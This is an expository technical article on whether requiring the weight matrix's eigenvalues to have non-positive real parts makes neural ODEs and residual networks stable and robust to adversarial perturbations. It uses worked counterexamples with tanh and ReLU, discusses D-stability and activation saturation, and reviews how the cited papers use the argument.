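# The eigenvalue condition for stable neural network dynamics and its use as a robustness certificate

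## What does the eigenvalue condition claim, and where does it come from?

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers to produce an answer. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of trained weights, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a fixed function (the activation function) to every entry. These networks classify ordinary test images very well, but they also give wrong answers on images that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation.

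*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) defines robustness against an attacker with budget ε. The attacker may replace the input x₀ by x₀ + ξ, where ξ is any vector of length at most ε in some chosen norm. The network is robust at x₀ if no such replacement makes it give a wrong label.

The eigenvalue condition requires that no eigenvalue of a network's weight matrix have a positive real part. One family of defences borrows this condition from the theory of differential equations, which studies when a small disturbance to a system dies out and when it grows. The argument is that a network that meets the condition is stable, and that a stable network cannot turn a small change of input into a large change of output. The condition is appealing because one can check it from the weights alone, without running the network.

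### Layers as time steps

The link to differential equations runs through the residual network, or ResNet, a design in which each layer computes a correction to its input and adds it on. Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, write a simple version of the layer as

x_{k+1} = x_k + hσ(Ax_k + b).

Here x_k is the list of n numbers that enters layer k, A is an n×n weight matrix, b is the bias, h is a positive step size, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. Subtract x_k from both sides and divide by h. The left-hand side becomes (x_{k+1} − x_k)/h, the average rate of change over a step of length h, and as h shrinks the layer turns into the differential equation

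x' = σ(Ax + b),

which runs from time 0 to a final time T. In the other direction, the residual layer is one step of Euler's method for solving that equation on a computer: work out the current direction of motion, follow it for a time h, repeat. Ten layers with h = 0.1 cover one unit of time. Kuehn and Wöhrer recover the usual ResNet by setting h = 1. In a real network the weights differ from layer to layer, so A becomes a function of time, A(t).

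A network whose hidden state evolves by a differential equation in this way is called a neural ordinary differential equation, or Neural ODE. Time takes the place of depth. This design alone does not protect the network from adversarial attacks. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) trained a plain Neural ODE that classified 99.6% of handwritten digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.29% under PGD, a standard attack that improves its perturbation over many small steps.

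How a small disturbance behaves depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the right-hand side. Entry i of σ(Ax + b) depends on x only through the i-th entry of Ax + b, so its derivative with respect to x_j is the slope of σ at that entry times A_ij. The Jacobian is therefore DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of these slopes. The usual activation functions never decrease, so the entries of D are never negative, though they do change as x moves. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has slopes between 0 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has slope 0 or 1.

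An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Av = λv. It can be complex, written λ = α + iω, where α is the real part.

### The linear theorem

Without the activation function and the bias, the equation becomes x' = Ax. Its exact solution is x(t) = e^{tA}x(0), where e^{tA} is the matrix exponential. If x(0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ = α + iω, this solution is x(0) multiplied by e^{λt}, which has magnitude e^{αt}. The solution therefore grows if α is positive and decays if α is negative, while ω only sets how fast it rotates.

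Kang and colleagues quote the exact theorem from linear control theory. The system x' = Ax is stable, meaning that every solution stays bounded, if and only if no eigenvalue of A has a positive real part and no eigenvalue with zero real part is defective. An eigenvalue is defective if it has fewer linearly independent eigenvectors than its multiplicity as a root of the characteristic polynomial det(A − λI). The system is asymptotically stable, meaning that every solution tends to 0, if and only if all eigenvalues have negative real parts.

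The clause about defective eigenvalues comes from the proof in *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), which uses the Jordan form. This change of coordinates, A = PJP⁻¹, gives a matrix J with the eigenvalues on its diagonal and, where an eigenvalue is defective, ones directly above the diagonal. A Jordan block of size m contributes e^{λt} times powers of t up to t^{m−1}. If α is negative, the exponential decays faster than any power of t grows. If α is zero, the exponential has constant size 1 and the powers of t grow without bound.

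Two dimensions are enough to see this. Let A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], written row by row. The characteristic polynomial is λ², so both eigenvalues are 0 and the eigenvalue condition holds. But Av = 0 forces the second entry of v to be 0, which leaves only one direction of eigenvectors where a non-defective eigenvalue would have two. Now put the activation function back, with σ = tanh and b = 0. Since Ax = (x₂, 0), the equation x' = tanh(Ax) becomes

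x₁' = tanh(x₂), x₂' = tanh(0) = 0.

A state that starts at (0, 0) stays there. If it starts at (0, ε), the second entry stays at ε and the first grows at the constant rate tanh(ε), so at time T the state is (T·tanh(ε), ε). With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the first entries of the two states differ by 100 × 0.00999967, or almost exactly 1, so the initial perturbation of 0.01 has grown about a hundredfold. A deeper network would make it grow further. Tanh flattens out only for large inputs, so it does not limit this growth when ε is small. Exactly defective matrices are rare in practice, but nearly defective matrices behave in much the same way for a long time.

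### Three properties that share the word "stable"

For x' = Ax, the exact definition of stability matters little. The difference between two solutions also solves the equation, so whatever holds for solutions near 0 holds for the difference between any two solutions. This argument fails when the right-hand side is non-linear. "Stability" can then mean at least three different properties, and papers on stable networks switch between them.

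An equilibrium is a state at which the right-hand side is zero, and it is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it. Kang and colleagues build their defence on this property, using the Hartman–Grobman theorem. Under this theorem, the flow near an equilibrium matches the linear flow of the Jacobian at that point, up to a continuous change of coordinates. The theorem applies only if no eigenvalue of that Jacobian has zero real part.

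Stable equilibria do not guarantee the much stronger property that any two trajectories that start close together stay close together, wherever they start. For example, the scalar equation x' = x − x³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. The derivative of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², equals −2 at both −1 and 1, so both are stable and attract nearby trajectories. Yet trajectories that start at 0.001 and −0.001 reach about 0.999 and −0.999 by time 10, because they start on opposite sides of the boundary at 0. A classifier that assigns each class its own resting state must have a boundary like this somewhere, and attackers look for inputs next to it.

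The remaining property fixes the time. Guglielmi and colleagues ask that any two solutions x and y satisfy

‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ C‖x(0) − y(0)‖

for a constant C of moderate size, the growth bound. Ruthotto and Haber (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Motivated by Partial Differential Equations*, demand more, namely a constant that does not depend on T. The difference matters. For a fixed T practically every network has some growth bound: if the Jacobian never stretches a vector by more than a factor L, then C = e^{LT} will do. With L = 2 and T = 10 this gives e²⁰, about 485 million, which protects nobody. What counts is the size of C.

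Robustness requires the growth bound because the attacker changes the state at time 0 and the final layer reads it at time T, so what would happen after T doesn't affect the answer. Kuehn and Wöhrer give the example of an input that lies further along another input's trajectory. The two follow the same path and would have the same long-run behavior, but at time T they are at different points on it and can receive different labels. Equilibrium stability matters for robustness only if one can show that the inputs start close enough to an equilibrium and that T is long enough for them to be drawn toward it.

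### Haber and Ruthotto's derivation

The eigenvalue condition for networks goes back to Haber and Ruthotto (2019), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, a paper that other researchers were already citing in 2017. Its main concern is training. In very deep networks the gradients that drive learning tend to explode or vanish, and Haber and Ruthotto trace both problems to the stability of the underlying differential equation. Adversarial attacks come up as a further reason to want stability. In the notation x' = σ(Ax + b), where A stands for the transpose of their weight matrix K, the argument has four steps:

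1. The network is a discretisation of x' = σ(A(t)x + b(t)) on the interval from 0 to T.
2. This equation is stable if A(t) changes slowly enough and no eigenvalue of its Jacobian has a positive real part at any time in the interval.
3. The Jacobian is D(t)A(t), and since σ never decreases, the diagonal entries of D(t) are never negative.
4. Therefore the requirement on the Jacobian holds as soon as A(t) changes slowly enough and none of its own eigenvalues has a positive real part.

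(A matrix and its transpose have the same eigenvalues, so it makes no difference whether one states the result for A or for K.)

The fourth step makes the condition practical. The Jacobian depends on the state, so checking it directly would require examining every state that any input could reach, whereas the matrix A can be read from the weights. The step assumes that multiplying by non-negative slopes cannot make an eigenvalue's real part positive, which is false for general matrices.

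Haber and Ruthotto treat the second step more carefully than some of their readers do. They cite a textbook for a more accurate statement in terms of kinematic eigenvalues, which are growth rates measured in coordinates that move with the solution. They also require the weights to change slowly, because eigenvalues alone determine stability only when the matrix is constant. To enforce this, they add a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the sum of ‖A_j − A_{j−1}‖² over neighbouring layers. They illustrate the problem with a deep network in which one layer rotates the features by 90 degrees while its neighbours leave them unchanged. Removing that layer changes the output drastically.

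However, the proviso sets no numerical limit, so nobody can check whether a trained network meets it. It also restricts only A(t), but the Jacobian D(t)A(t) depends on the slopes in D(t) too, and these change with the state even if every layer has identical weights.

The matrix [[0, 1], [0, 0]] poses another problem for the second step. It is constant, so it meets the requirement of slow change. Its Jacobian under tanh is [[0, d], [0, 0]], where d is the slope at x₂, so both eigenvalues are 0 everywhere on every trajectory. All the requirements hold, yet the distance between two trajectories can still grow in proportion to T. The step holds if "stable" means only that some growth bound exists for each T, but that definition rules out almost nothing. The step as stated fails under the definition that the same two researchers adopted in 2018, which requires a constant independent of T.

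### Growing, decaying and rotating

Haber and Ruthotto illustrate the condition with three small networks that differ only in the matrix A. Each has ten identical layers, with σ = tanh, h = 0.1 and b = 0, and receives the inputs (0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, −0.1) and (0, 0.5). They show the results as drawings of the paths. The figures in the table come from a separate calculation, which applies x + 0.1·tanh(Ax) ten times to (0.1, 0.1). In the first network, for example, Ax = (2x₁, −2x₁ + 2x₂) = (0.2, 0), so the first layer moves the state to (0.1 + 0.1·tanh(0.2), 0.1) = (0.1197, 0.1). The input (−0.1, −0.1) always ends at the negative of the point where (0.1, 0.1) ends, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). These two inputs start 0.283 apart.

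| Network | A | Eigenvalues | (0.1, 0.1) after ten layers | Final distance | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | [[2, 0], [−2, 2]] | 2, 2 | (0.538, −0.273) | 1.207 | 4.27 |
| Decaying | [[−2, 2], [0, −2]] | −2, −2 | (0.038, 0.011) | 0.079 | 0.28 |
| Rotating | [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] | i, −i | (0.146, −0.030) | 0.297 | 1.05 |

The growing network drives two similar inputs apart, so Haber and Ruthotto conclude that it cannot be expected to generalise. They also reject the decaying network, although it comfortably meets the eigenvalue condition, because it pulls every input towards the origin. In a deep enough version, the differences between inputs disappear, along with the gradients that training needs. The rotating network roughly preserves distances. Without the activation function, it would preserve them exactly in continuous time, because Ax is perpendicular to x and so the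 length of x stays constant. *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* also uses this property of such matrices. The excess of 5% comes from the finite step size.

They therefore recommend a stronger condition than the original one, that the real parts of the eigenvalues be close to zero. They then propose several designs that achieve this. The simplest uses an antisymmetric weight matrix (one whose transpose is its negative).

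This preference serves learning more than defence. A defender might want some decay, since it shrinks the attacker's change along with everything else, and Haber and Ruthotto acknowledge that a moderately lossy network may handle noisy inputs better. The theory also gives the weakest guarantees when real parts are near zero. At exactly zero, the linear theorem needs its clause about defective eigenvalues, and the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply.

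The example is also a weak test of the step from A to DA, which is only in doubt when the slopes differ a lot from one another. For the two nearby inputs, every slope in the decaying and rotating networks stays above 0.96, so D is almost the identity matrix and the networks are almost linear. Their good behaviour therefore mainly confirms the linear theorem.

### From eigenvalues to an unchanged answer

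Later papers adopted the argument and sometimes stated it more strongly. In *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017), Chang, Meng and colleagues, including Haber and Ruthotto, call the requirement on the Jacobian "a sufficient condition for stability" and state it without the proviso about slow change. They also name adversarial attacks as a consequence of instability. *Anti-Symmetric DGN* (2022) extends the reasoning to networks that operate on graphs. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) still lists constraints on the Jacobian's eigenvalues among the ways to stabilise Neural ODEs, but credits them only with stability around equilibrium points.

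Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, call it "generally false" that eigenvalues of the Jacobian with strictly negative real parts suffice for stability, a claim they attribute to Haber and Ruthotto among others. Ruthotto and Haber had acknowledged a related difficulty in 2018, writing that the spectral properties of the Jacobian are unknown for layers with two independent weight matrices, one before the activation function and one after it.

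An argument that starts from the eigenvalues of A and ends with a network that resists attack has to make five separate inferences:

- From A to DA. The condition concerns the weights, but a disturbance responds to the Jacobian, and unequal slopes can give DA an eigenvalue with positive real part when A has none.

- From DA to trajectories. A very small disturbance v obeys v' = D(t)Av, the variational equation, whose matrix changes as the state moves. Guglielmi and colleagues point out that v need not decay even if D(t)A has only eigenvalues with negative real parts at every moment.

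- From long time to finite depth. Eigenvalues describe what happens eventually. Kang and colleagues accordingly promise a small effect on the output for large enough T, but a network stops at the T it has, and a disturbance that will eventually vanish may be at its largest just then.

- From continuous time to layers. The theorems concern the differential equation, while the attacker faces a finite number of steps, often with h = 1. The two agree only up to an error. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) bounds one such error, the one that arises from running N layers of step size 1/N backwards by an approximate rule, and finds that it shrinks like 1/N.

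- From a bounded distance to an unchanged answer. After time T a final layer converts the state into a label, and even a small shift can change the label if the state lies near the boundary between two classes. Kang and colleagues give the extreme case of a Neural ODE that leaves its input exactly as it was. Its growth bound is 1 and it offers no protection. Kuehn and Wöhrer ran into something similar in a two-dimensional experiment. When they penalised the growth of perturbations over the whole time interval, the trajectories became shorter, but the final layer adjusted to compensate and the boundary between the classes hardly moved.

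## Does a non-decreasing activation function preserve the condition?

No, the condition can hold for A and fail for DA, even in networks with only two units, with either tanh or ReLU. Haber and Ruthotto rely on the slopes never being negative. That is enough in one dimension, where A is a single number a and the Jacobian is da, because multiplying a negative number by a non-negative d cannot make it positive. It is also enough when all slopes equal the same number d, since every eigenvalue λ of A then becomes dλ. But unequal slopes rescale the rows of A by different amounts, which can change the sign of an eigenvalue's real part.

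*End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) correctly notes that strict monotonicity determines the sign of the slope factors but not the sign of the full Jacobian, which also contains the weights. Its convergence theorem therefore makes a separate assumption about the Jacobian.

### A counterexample with two units

The example that follows is a fresh calculation rather than one from the literature, and a reader can check it by hand. Let

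A = [[1, −2], [4, −1.5]].

The eigenvalues of a 2×2 matrix depend only on its trace τ (the sum of the diagonal entries) and its determinant Δ, through λ = τ/2 ± √(τ²/4 − Δ). Here τ = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and Δ = 1·(−1.5) − (−2)·4 = 6.5, which gives λ = −0.25 ± 2.54i. Both real parts are negative, so A is a Hurwitz matrix and meets the eigenvalue condition.

Now suppose that the slope is 1 at the first unit and 0.5 at the second. Multiplying by D = diag(1, 0.5) halves the second row:

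DA = [[1, −2], [2, −0.75]].

The trace is now 0.25 and the determinant 3.25, so the eigenvalues are 0.125 ± 1.80i. The real parts have become positive.

This happens because the diagonal entries of A have opposite signs. The first unit reinforces itself at rate 1, and the second damps itself at rate 1.5. The linear system is stable because the damping outweighs the reinforcement. With slopes d₁ and d₂, the trace is d₁ − 1.5d₂ and the determinant is 6.5d₁d₂. When the determinant is positive, the real parts of the eigenvalues have the same sign as the trace, so they become positive once d₂ falls below two thirds of d₁.

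In the table, the first slope stays at 1 while the second decreases. The last column gives the absolute value of the second entry of Ax + b at which tanh has the second slope. The first entry is 0 throughout.

| Second slope d₂ | Eigenvalues of DA | Second entry of Ax + b under tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 ± 2.54i | 0 |
| 2/3 | ± 2.08i | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 ± 1.80i | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.425 ± 0.69i | 1.82 |
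| 0 | 1 and 0 | never reached |

Because A is invertible, Ax + b takes every possible value as x varies, so every combination of slopes that the activation function allows occurs at some state. With b = 0, the slopes 1 and 0.5 occur at x = (0.27, 0.14), where Ax = (0, 0.88). This state is well within the range of ordinary inputs.

The table also shows that stability is lost when a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis. This is the only possible crossing in any number of dimensions, because no eigenvalue can pass through zero. The determinant of DA is the product of the determinants of D and A, so it is never zero when A is Hurwitz and the slopes are positive. The instability therefore first appears as a growing oscillation. A is D-stable if no choice of positive slopes produces such a crossing, and *Unifying matrix stability concepts with a view to applications* (2019) places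 this property among many related ones.

### Tanh: the origin attracts and distant states spiral away

An unstable Jacobian at one state does not prove that trajectories diverge, because they may leave that state before the instability has much effect. For tanh, we can determine whether they diverge by following them. With b = 0 and y = Ax, we have y' = Ax' = A·tanh(y). Since A is invertible, x can be recovered from y.

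Far from both axes, each entry of tanh(y) is practically 1 or −1, so the velocity is constant within each quadrant:

- Where y₁ > 0 and y₂ > 0, it is A(1, 1) = (−1, 2.5).
- Where y₁ < 0 and y₂ > 0, it is A(−1, 1) = (−3, −5.5).
- In the two opposite quadrants, the signs reverse.

Consider a trajectory that starts at (r, 0) with r large. The first entry falls at speed 1 and reaches zero at time r, when the second entry has risen to 2.5r. The second entry then falls at speed 5.5 and reaches zero after another 2.5r/5.5 = 5r/11. In that time the first entry moves to −3 × 5r/11 = −15r/11. Half a turn therefore multiplies the distance from the origin by 15/11, or about 1.36. The other half-turn mirrors this one, so a full turn multiplies the distance by (15/11)², or about 1.86.

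Tanh differs noticeably from ±1 only within a few units of an axis. This difference shifts the path by a limited amount at each crossing, while the gain per half-turn, 4r/11, grows with r. The trajectory therefore spirals outward when r is large enough.

The growth comes entirely from the crossings. Where the path crosses y₁ = 0, the first slope is close to 1 and the second is close to 0. This is the last row of the table, with an eigenvalue of 1, and the crossing multiplies the first entry of a small perturbation by 3. Where the path crosses y₂ = 0, the first slope is close to 0 and the second is close to 1. The non-zero eigenvalue is then −1.5, and the second entry shrinks to 5/11 of its size. The product of the two factors is 15/11, as before. Perturbations grow overall because the network moves more slowly through the amplifying region, even though it damps them at a faster rate than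 it amplifies them.

Trajectories near the origin spiral inward instead, because tanh has slope 1 at zero, so D is the identity there and the Jacobian is A itself. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a standard result about flows in the plane, at least one closed orbit must lie between the inward and outward spirals. An attacker who can push an input across such an orbit can make it move away forever rather than settle at the origin.

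The outward drift is slow, though. Half a turn takes 16r/11 units of time and adds 4r/11 to the distance, an average of 1/4 per unit of time. The drift may never appear in a shallow network. The calculation refutes the claim that the condition gives stability for arbitrary depth and arbitrary inputs, but it doesn't show that a typical tanh network with this property is fragile.

### ReLU: fast growth within a short time

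With ReLU the same matrix does damage much sooner. Take b = 0 again and start at x = (−1.9, −1). Then

Ax = (−1.9 + 2, −7.6 + 1.5) = (0.1, −6.1),

so the first unit is active and the second is off. The second coordinate stays at −1, and the first obeys x₁' = x₁ − 2x₂ = x₁ + 2. Its solution is x₁(t) = −2 + 0.1eᵗ. An attacker who adds 0.01 to the first coordinate changes this to −2 + 0.11eᵗ, and the gap between the two trajectories is 0.01eᵗ. By t = 2.7 it has grown about 15-fold, to 0.15. At around that time the second unit switches on and starts to provide the damping that the eigenvalues of A promised.

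In this case the gap eventually closes. The perturbed input lies further along the original trajectory, and both trajectories settle at the same point, near (0.58, 1.54). But this happens too late to help a network that takes its output at T = 2.7.

A small change to the matrix makes the failure permanent. Reverse the signs of the two off-diagonal entries:

B = [[1, 2], [−4, −1.5]].

The trace and determinant are the same as before, so the eigenvalues are still −0.25 ± 2.54i. At x = (1, 0), Bx = (1, −4), so the first unit is active and the second is off. The state at time t is (eᵗ, 0), which gives Bx = (eᵗ, −4eᵗ), so the second unit never switches on. The state keeps growing exponentially, even though every state decays to zero in the linear system x' = Bx. The gap between this trajectory and one starting at (1.01, 0) is 0.01eᵗ, which reaches 220 by t = 10.

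With tanh, the matrices A and B behave identically because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the sign of the second coordinate turns one system into the other. ReLU lacks this symmetry, so two networks with the same eigenvalues can have different long-run behaviour, and no test based on the eigenvalues alone can distinguish them.

In general, the condition survives ReLU only if every principal submatrix of A satisfies it. A principal submatrix is what remains after deleting some rows of A and the columns with the same numbers. A unit that is off has slope 0, which turns its row of DA into zeros, so the non-zero eigenvalues of DA are those of the submatrix for the active units. The principal submatrices of size one are the diagonal entries of A, so none of these may be positive. Both A and B break this rule because their first diagonal entry is positive.

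The weight matrix of a network with n units has 2ⁿ − 1 principal submatrices, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. Having to check them all removes the practical appeal of the eigenvalue condition. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023), a thesis with a chapter on recurrent networks, similarly concludes that if a weight matrix is Hurwitz but lacks the stronger property of diagonal stability, one would have to check each principal submatrix separately, and that passing every check would be necessary but not sufficient for the non-linear network to be stable.

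### What depends on the choice of activation function

Monotonicity doesn't determine where an activation function equals zero or how its slope varies, and both matter here. The zeros determine whether the dynamics has any resting states, and the slope at each zero determines whether A gives any information about the corresponding states.

| Activation | Slopes | Resting states of x' = σ(Ax + b) | Jacobian there |
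|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | above 0, at most 1 | Ax + b = 0 | A |
| ReLU | 0 or 1 | every x at which no entry of Ax + b is positive | 0 when all entries are negative |
| Leaky ReLU | m or 1 | Ax + b = 0 | undefined, slopes jump |
| Logistic function | above 0, at most 1/4 | none | – |
| Softplus | between 0 and 1 | none | – |
| SiLU | about −0.1 to 1.1 | Ax + b = 0 | A/2 |

With tanh, if A is Hurwitz, Ax + b = 0 has exactly one solution. All slopes equal 1 at this equilibrium, so the eigenvalues of A correctly show that it attracts nearby states. *Stability-Informed Initialization of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) also relies on equal slopes to choose initial weights. It assumes small biases and an activation function that is linear around zero, so that all units share a slope κ there, and chooses weights that give the linearised system the desired eigenvalues. Within that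 region, if A is Hurwitz, so is DA. How far beyond it this remains true depends on A. For A = [[1, −2], [4, −1.5]], the Jacobian can become unstable once the second entry of Ax + b exceeds 0.66 in absolute value.

ReLU networks have a different kind of resting state. Wherever all units are off, the state does not change and the Jacobian is zero. A small perturbation there neither grows nor decays, whatever the eigenvalues of A. *Selection dynamics for deep neural networks* (2019), which studies a continuous-depth model, also finds that ReLU and leaky ReLU behave worse than other activation functions. It proves that, for ReLU with time-independent weights that satisfy a positivity condition, the norm of the solution grows at most linearly.

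The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), are always positive. Every coordinate of x then increases forever, so there is no equilibrium for the eigenvalue condition to make stable. The lack of an equilibrium does not by itself rule out the growth bound. For example, the scalar equation x' = log(1 + e⁻ˣ) has no equilibrium, but its trajectories move closer together. Subtracting ½ from the logistic function can restore an equilibrium. This turns the function into ½·tanh(z/2) without changing its slope at any z, so the Jacobian remains the same function of the state. The Jacobian alone therefore does not determine whether an equilibrium exists.

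The argument does not cover SiLU, defined as z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is popular in modern networks but decreases for inputs below about −1.28. Its slope d is slightly negative there, and even the one-dimensional version fails because da is positive when a is negative.

A minimum slope can help, as in leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number m instead of replacing them with zero. For the matrices A and B, the least favourable slopes are 1 and m, and the real parts of the eigenvalues stay at or below zero for every combination of slopes exactly when m is at least 2/3. A common choice, m = 0.01, is far too small. With that value and the matrix B, a trajectory starting at (1, −0.043) keeps its direction and grows like e^{0.91t}, almost as fast as with ReLU.

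Guglielmi and colleagues rescale the activation function so that its slopes lie between m and 1, and *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) describes the required change as slight. The minimum slope keeps the ratio between any two slopes to at most 1/m. The slope of tanh has no positive minimum over all inputs, but it has one on any bounded range. If no entry of Ax + b exceeds 2 in size, the slopes stay above 0.07, which still allows a ratio of up to about 14 to 1.

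### Saturation weakens contraction without changing its sign

Slopes can also cause problems when they are all equal. Tanh saturates, meaning that it flattens out for large inputs. If every slope shrinks to δ, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian become δλ, and their real parts stay negative but approach zero. For A = [[1, −2], [4, −1.5]] over T = 10, the real part contributes a factor of e^{−2.5} = 0.08 when all slopes are 1, and e^{−0.025} = 0.98 when all slopes are 0.01. The network still meets the condition at every saturated state, but it barely damps perturbations there.

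Matzakos (2026) proves this in *Activation Saturation and Floquet Spectrum Collapse in Neural ODEs* for Neural ODEs whose right-hand side is a multilayer network. The network's Jacobian is a product of weight matrices with a slope matrix between each consecutive pair. If q of the hidden layers have slopes of at most δ throughout some region, and no slope anywhere exceeds 1, the norm of the Jacobian in that region is at most C·δ^q, where C is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. *Activation Saturation and Jacobian Attenuation in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, a short account of the same work from the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg (FAU), gives an example in which three layers with δ = 0.1 reduce the bound by a factor of 1,000.

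The theorem also covers repeating orbits that stay within the saturated region. The Floquet exponents of such an orbit are the average rates at which small perturbations around it grow or decay. Matzakos proves that they all lie between −C·δ^q and C·δ^q, so deep saturation rules out both strong contraction and strong instability. This is a mixed result for a defender, because a saturated network passes on an attacker's perturbation at roughly its original size.

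To illustrate the theorem, Matzakos trained a tanh network with 256 hidden units to imitate the Stuart–Landau oscillator, a two-dimensional system whose trajectories all approach a circle, except for the one that rests at the origin. One loop around the circle shrinks a small area to about 3.5 millionths of its size. The experiment added a fixed offset to the inputs of all hidden units, so that none could cross zero on the orbit, and multiplied those inputs by a scale s:

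| Scale s | Largest slope δ | Factor by which one loop changes a small area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| 15 | practically 0 | 1 |

At s = 15 the circle no longer attracts anything. Raising s enlarges the weights only in proportion to s but shrinks the slopes exponentially.

The experiment confirms the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often training leads to it. Matzakos reports a low training error, about 0.001, at s = 1, whereas contraction is lost at larger values of s. The practical evidence comes from companion experiments on the Morris–Lecar model, a standard model of a firing neuron. A tanh network failed to reproduce sustained oscillations in any of the three regimes tested, while a SiLU network succeeded in all three. FAU adds that further training made the tanh network's oscillations worse. Saturation would explain this, but it is still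 unclear whether training enlarges the weights enough to compensate for small slopes.

Matzakos exempts SiLU, ReLU and ELU (which resembles ReLU but curves smoothly towards −1 for negative inputs) from the theorem because they do not saturate. This is true only for large positive inputs, where their slopes equal or approach 1. For large negative inputs, the slope of ReLU is 0 and the slopes of the other two approach 0, so networks that use them can also lose contraction if enough of their units receive such inputs.

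The theorem also stops applying once a unit's input crosses zero, where the slope of tanh is 1, as happens in the outward spiral under tanh. A distant trajectory spends nearly all its time in saturated regions, where perturbations hardly change, and the brief crossings between these regions determine whether it moves inward or outward.

### The inference in print, and the networks built on it

Newman, Horesh and colleagues (2018) repeat the argument from monotonicity in *Stable Tensor Neural Networks for Rapid Deep Learning*. They arrange the weights in three-dimensional arrays and define a product for them that amounts to multiplication by a large structured matrix. They write that because σ is typically monotonic, the stability of the network depends on the eigenvalues of that matrix, and they require the real parts to be at most zero. The inference from monotonicity does not hold in general,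 and Haber and Ruthotto make the same error.

Neither group relies on this for the networks they recommend. Newman and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust eigenvalues during training, so they build in the structure [[0, W], [−Wᵀ, 0]], which is antisymmetric for every choice of weights W. Haber and Ruthotto propose a plain antisymmetric matrix, optionally minus a small multiple of the identity, and offer the same block structure as an alternative.

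For antisymmetric matrices the step from A to DA is valid, and Chang and colleagues supply a proof. Suppose that DAv = λv with all slopes positive. Multiply by the inverse of D and then by v*, the conjugate transpose of v, to get

v*Av = λ·v*D⁻¹v.

The left-hand side is purely imaginary because A is antisymmetric, and v*D⁻¹v is positive, so λ must be imaginary too, whatever the slopes are. Chang and colleagues use a generalised inverse to cover slopes of zero, which occur with ReLU. *Anti-Symmetric DGN* extends the proof to graph networks, provided that the term that aggregates information from a node's neighbours excludes the node's own state.

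Symmetric, negative definite matrices also preserve the condition, for a related reason. *NAIS-Net* (2018) uses such a matrix A with tanh. The matrix DA then has the same eigenvalues as D^{1/2}AD^{1/2}, which is also symmetric and negative definite, so they are all real and negative. The bound on the eigenvalue closest to zero has the smallest slope as a factor, so this design also loses contraction when its units saturate. Haber and Ruthotto's third proposal, a second-order equation with the weight matrix −CᵀC, relies on the same symmetry.

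*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents a valid design but justifies it with an invalid argument. Its network uses A − γI, where A is antisymmetric and γ is a small positive damping constant. The paper shows that D(A − γI) has the same eigenvalues as D^{1/2}(A − γI)D^{1/2}, then concludes that their real parts are negative because those of A − γI are negative and D is positive. The same reasoning would apply to [[1, −2], [4, −1.5]], where the conclusion is false. The result holds for this network because A is antisymmetric. The symmetric part of D^{1/2}(A − γI)D^{1/2} is therefore −γD, which is negative definite, and this forces the real parts to be negative.

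The gap does matter if the eigenvalue condition is imposed as a constraint during training. Haber and Ruthotto also suggest this option, which would leave the weight matrix unrestricted but require computationally intensive eigenvalue calculations. Both A and B would satisfy such a constraint.

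## For which matrices is the dynamics stable under every such activation?

The eigenvalue condition does not guarantee stability when the activation slopes are unequal, so we need a condition on A that guarantees it for every choice of slopes. A matrix A is D-stable if DA is Hurwitz for every diagonal matrix D with positive entries. For tanh and an invertible A, D-stability is equivalent to the Jacobian being Hurwitz at every state, because every combination of tanh slopes occurs at some state. D-stability also allows slopes above 1, but this adds no restriction. Scaling D by a positive constant scales the eigenvalues of DA by the same constant, which preserves the signs of their real parts.

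ReLU also has slopes of zero, which the definition of D-stability excludes. But eigenvalues vary continuously with D, so if A is D-stable, no eigenvalue of DA can have a positive real part when some slopes are zero. D-stability therefore guarantees the original, non-strict form of the condition for every non-decreasing activation function.

### A problem from economics

According to the survey *Unifying matrix stability concepts with a view to applications*, Enthoven and Arrow raised this question in 1956 in a model of expected prices, and Arrow and McManus posed it in general form in 1958: if A is stable, when is DA stable? In the simplest version, the prices p in several markets, measured from their equilibrium values, obey p' = GAp. The matrix A describes how an imbalance in one market affects the others, and the diagonal matrix G contains the speed at which each market adjusts. An economist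 who doesn't know these speeds needs a condition on A alone. In a neural network, the activation slopes take the place of the speeds.

For two units the answer takes a few lines. A 2×2 matrix is Hurwitz exactly when its trace is negative and its determinant is positive. The determinant of DA is d₁d₂·det A, so it is positive for all slopes if det A is. The trace is d₁a₁₁ + d₂a₂₂. If a₁₁ is positive, a small enough d₂ makes the trace positive too, and the same holds with the units exchanged. A 2×2 matrix is therefore D-stable if and only if

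- its determinant is positive,
- neither diagonal entry is positive, and
- at least one diagonal entry is negative.

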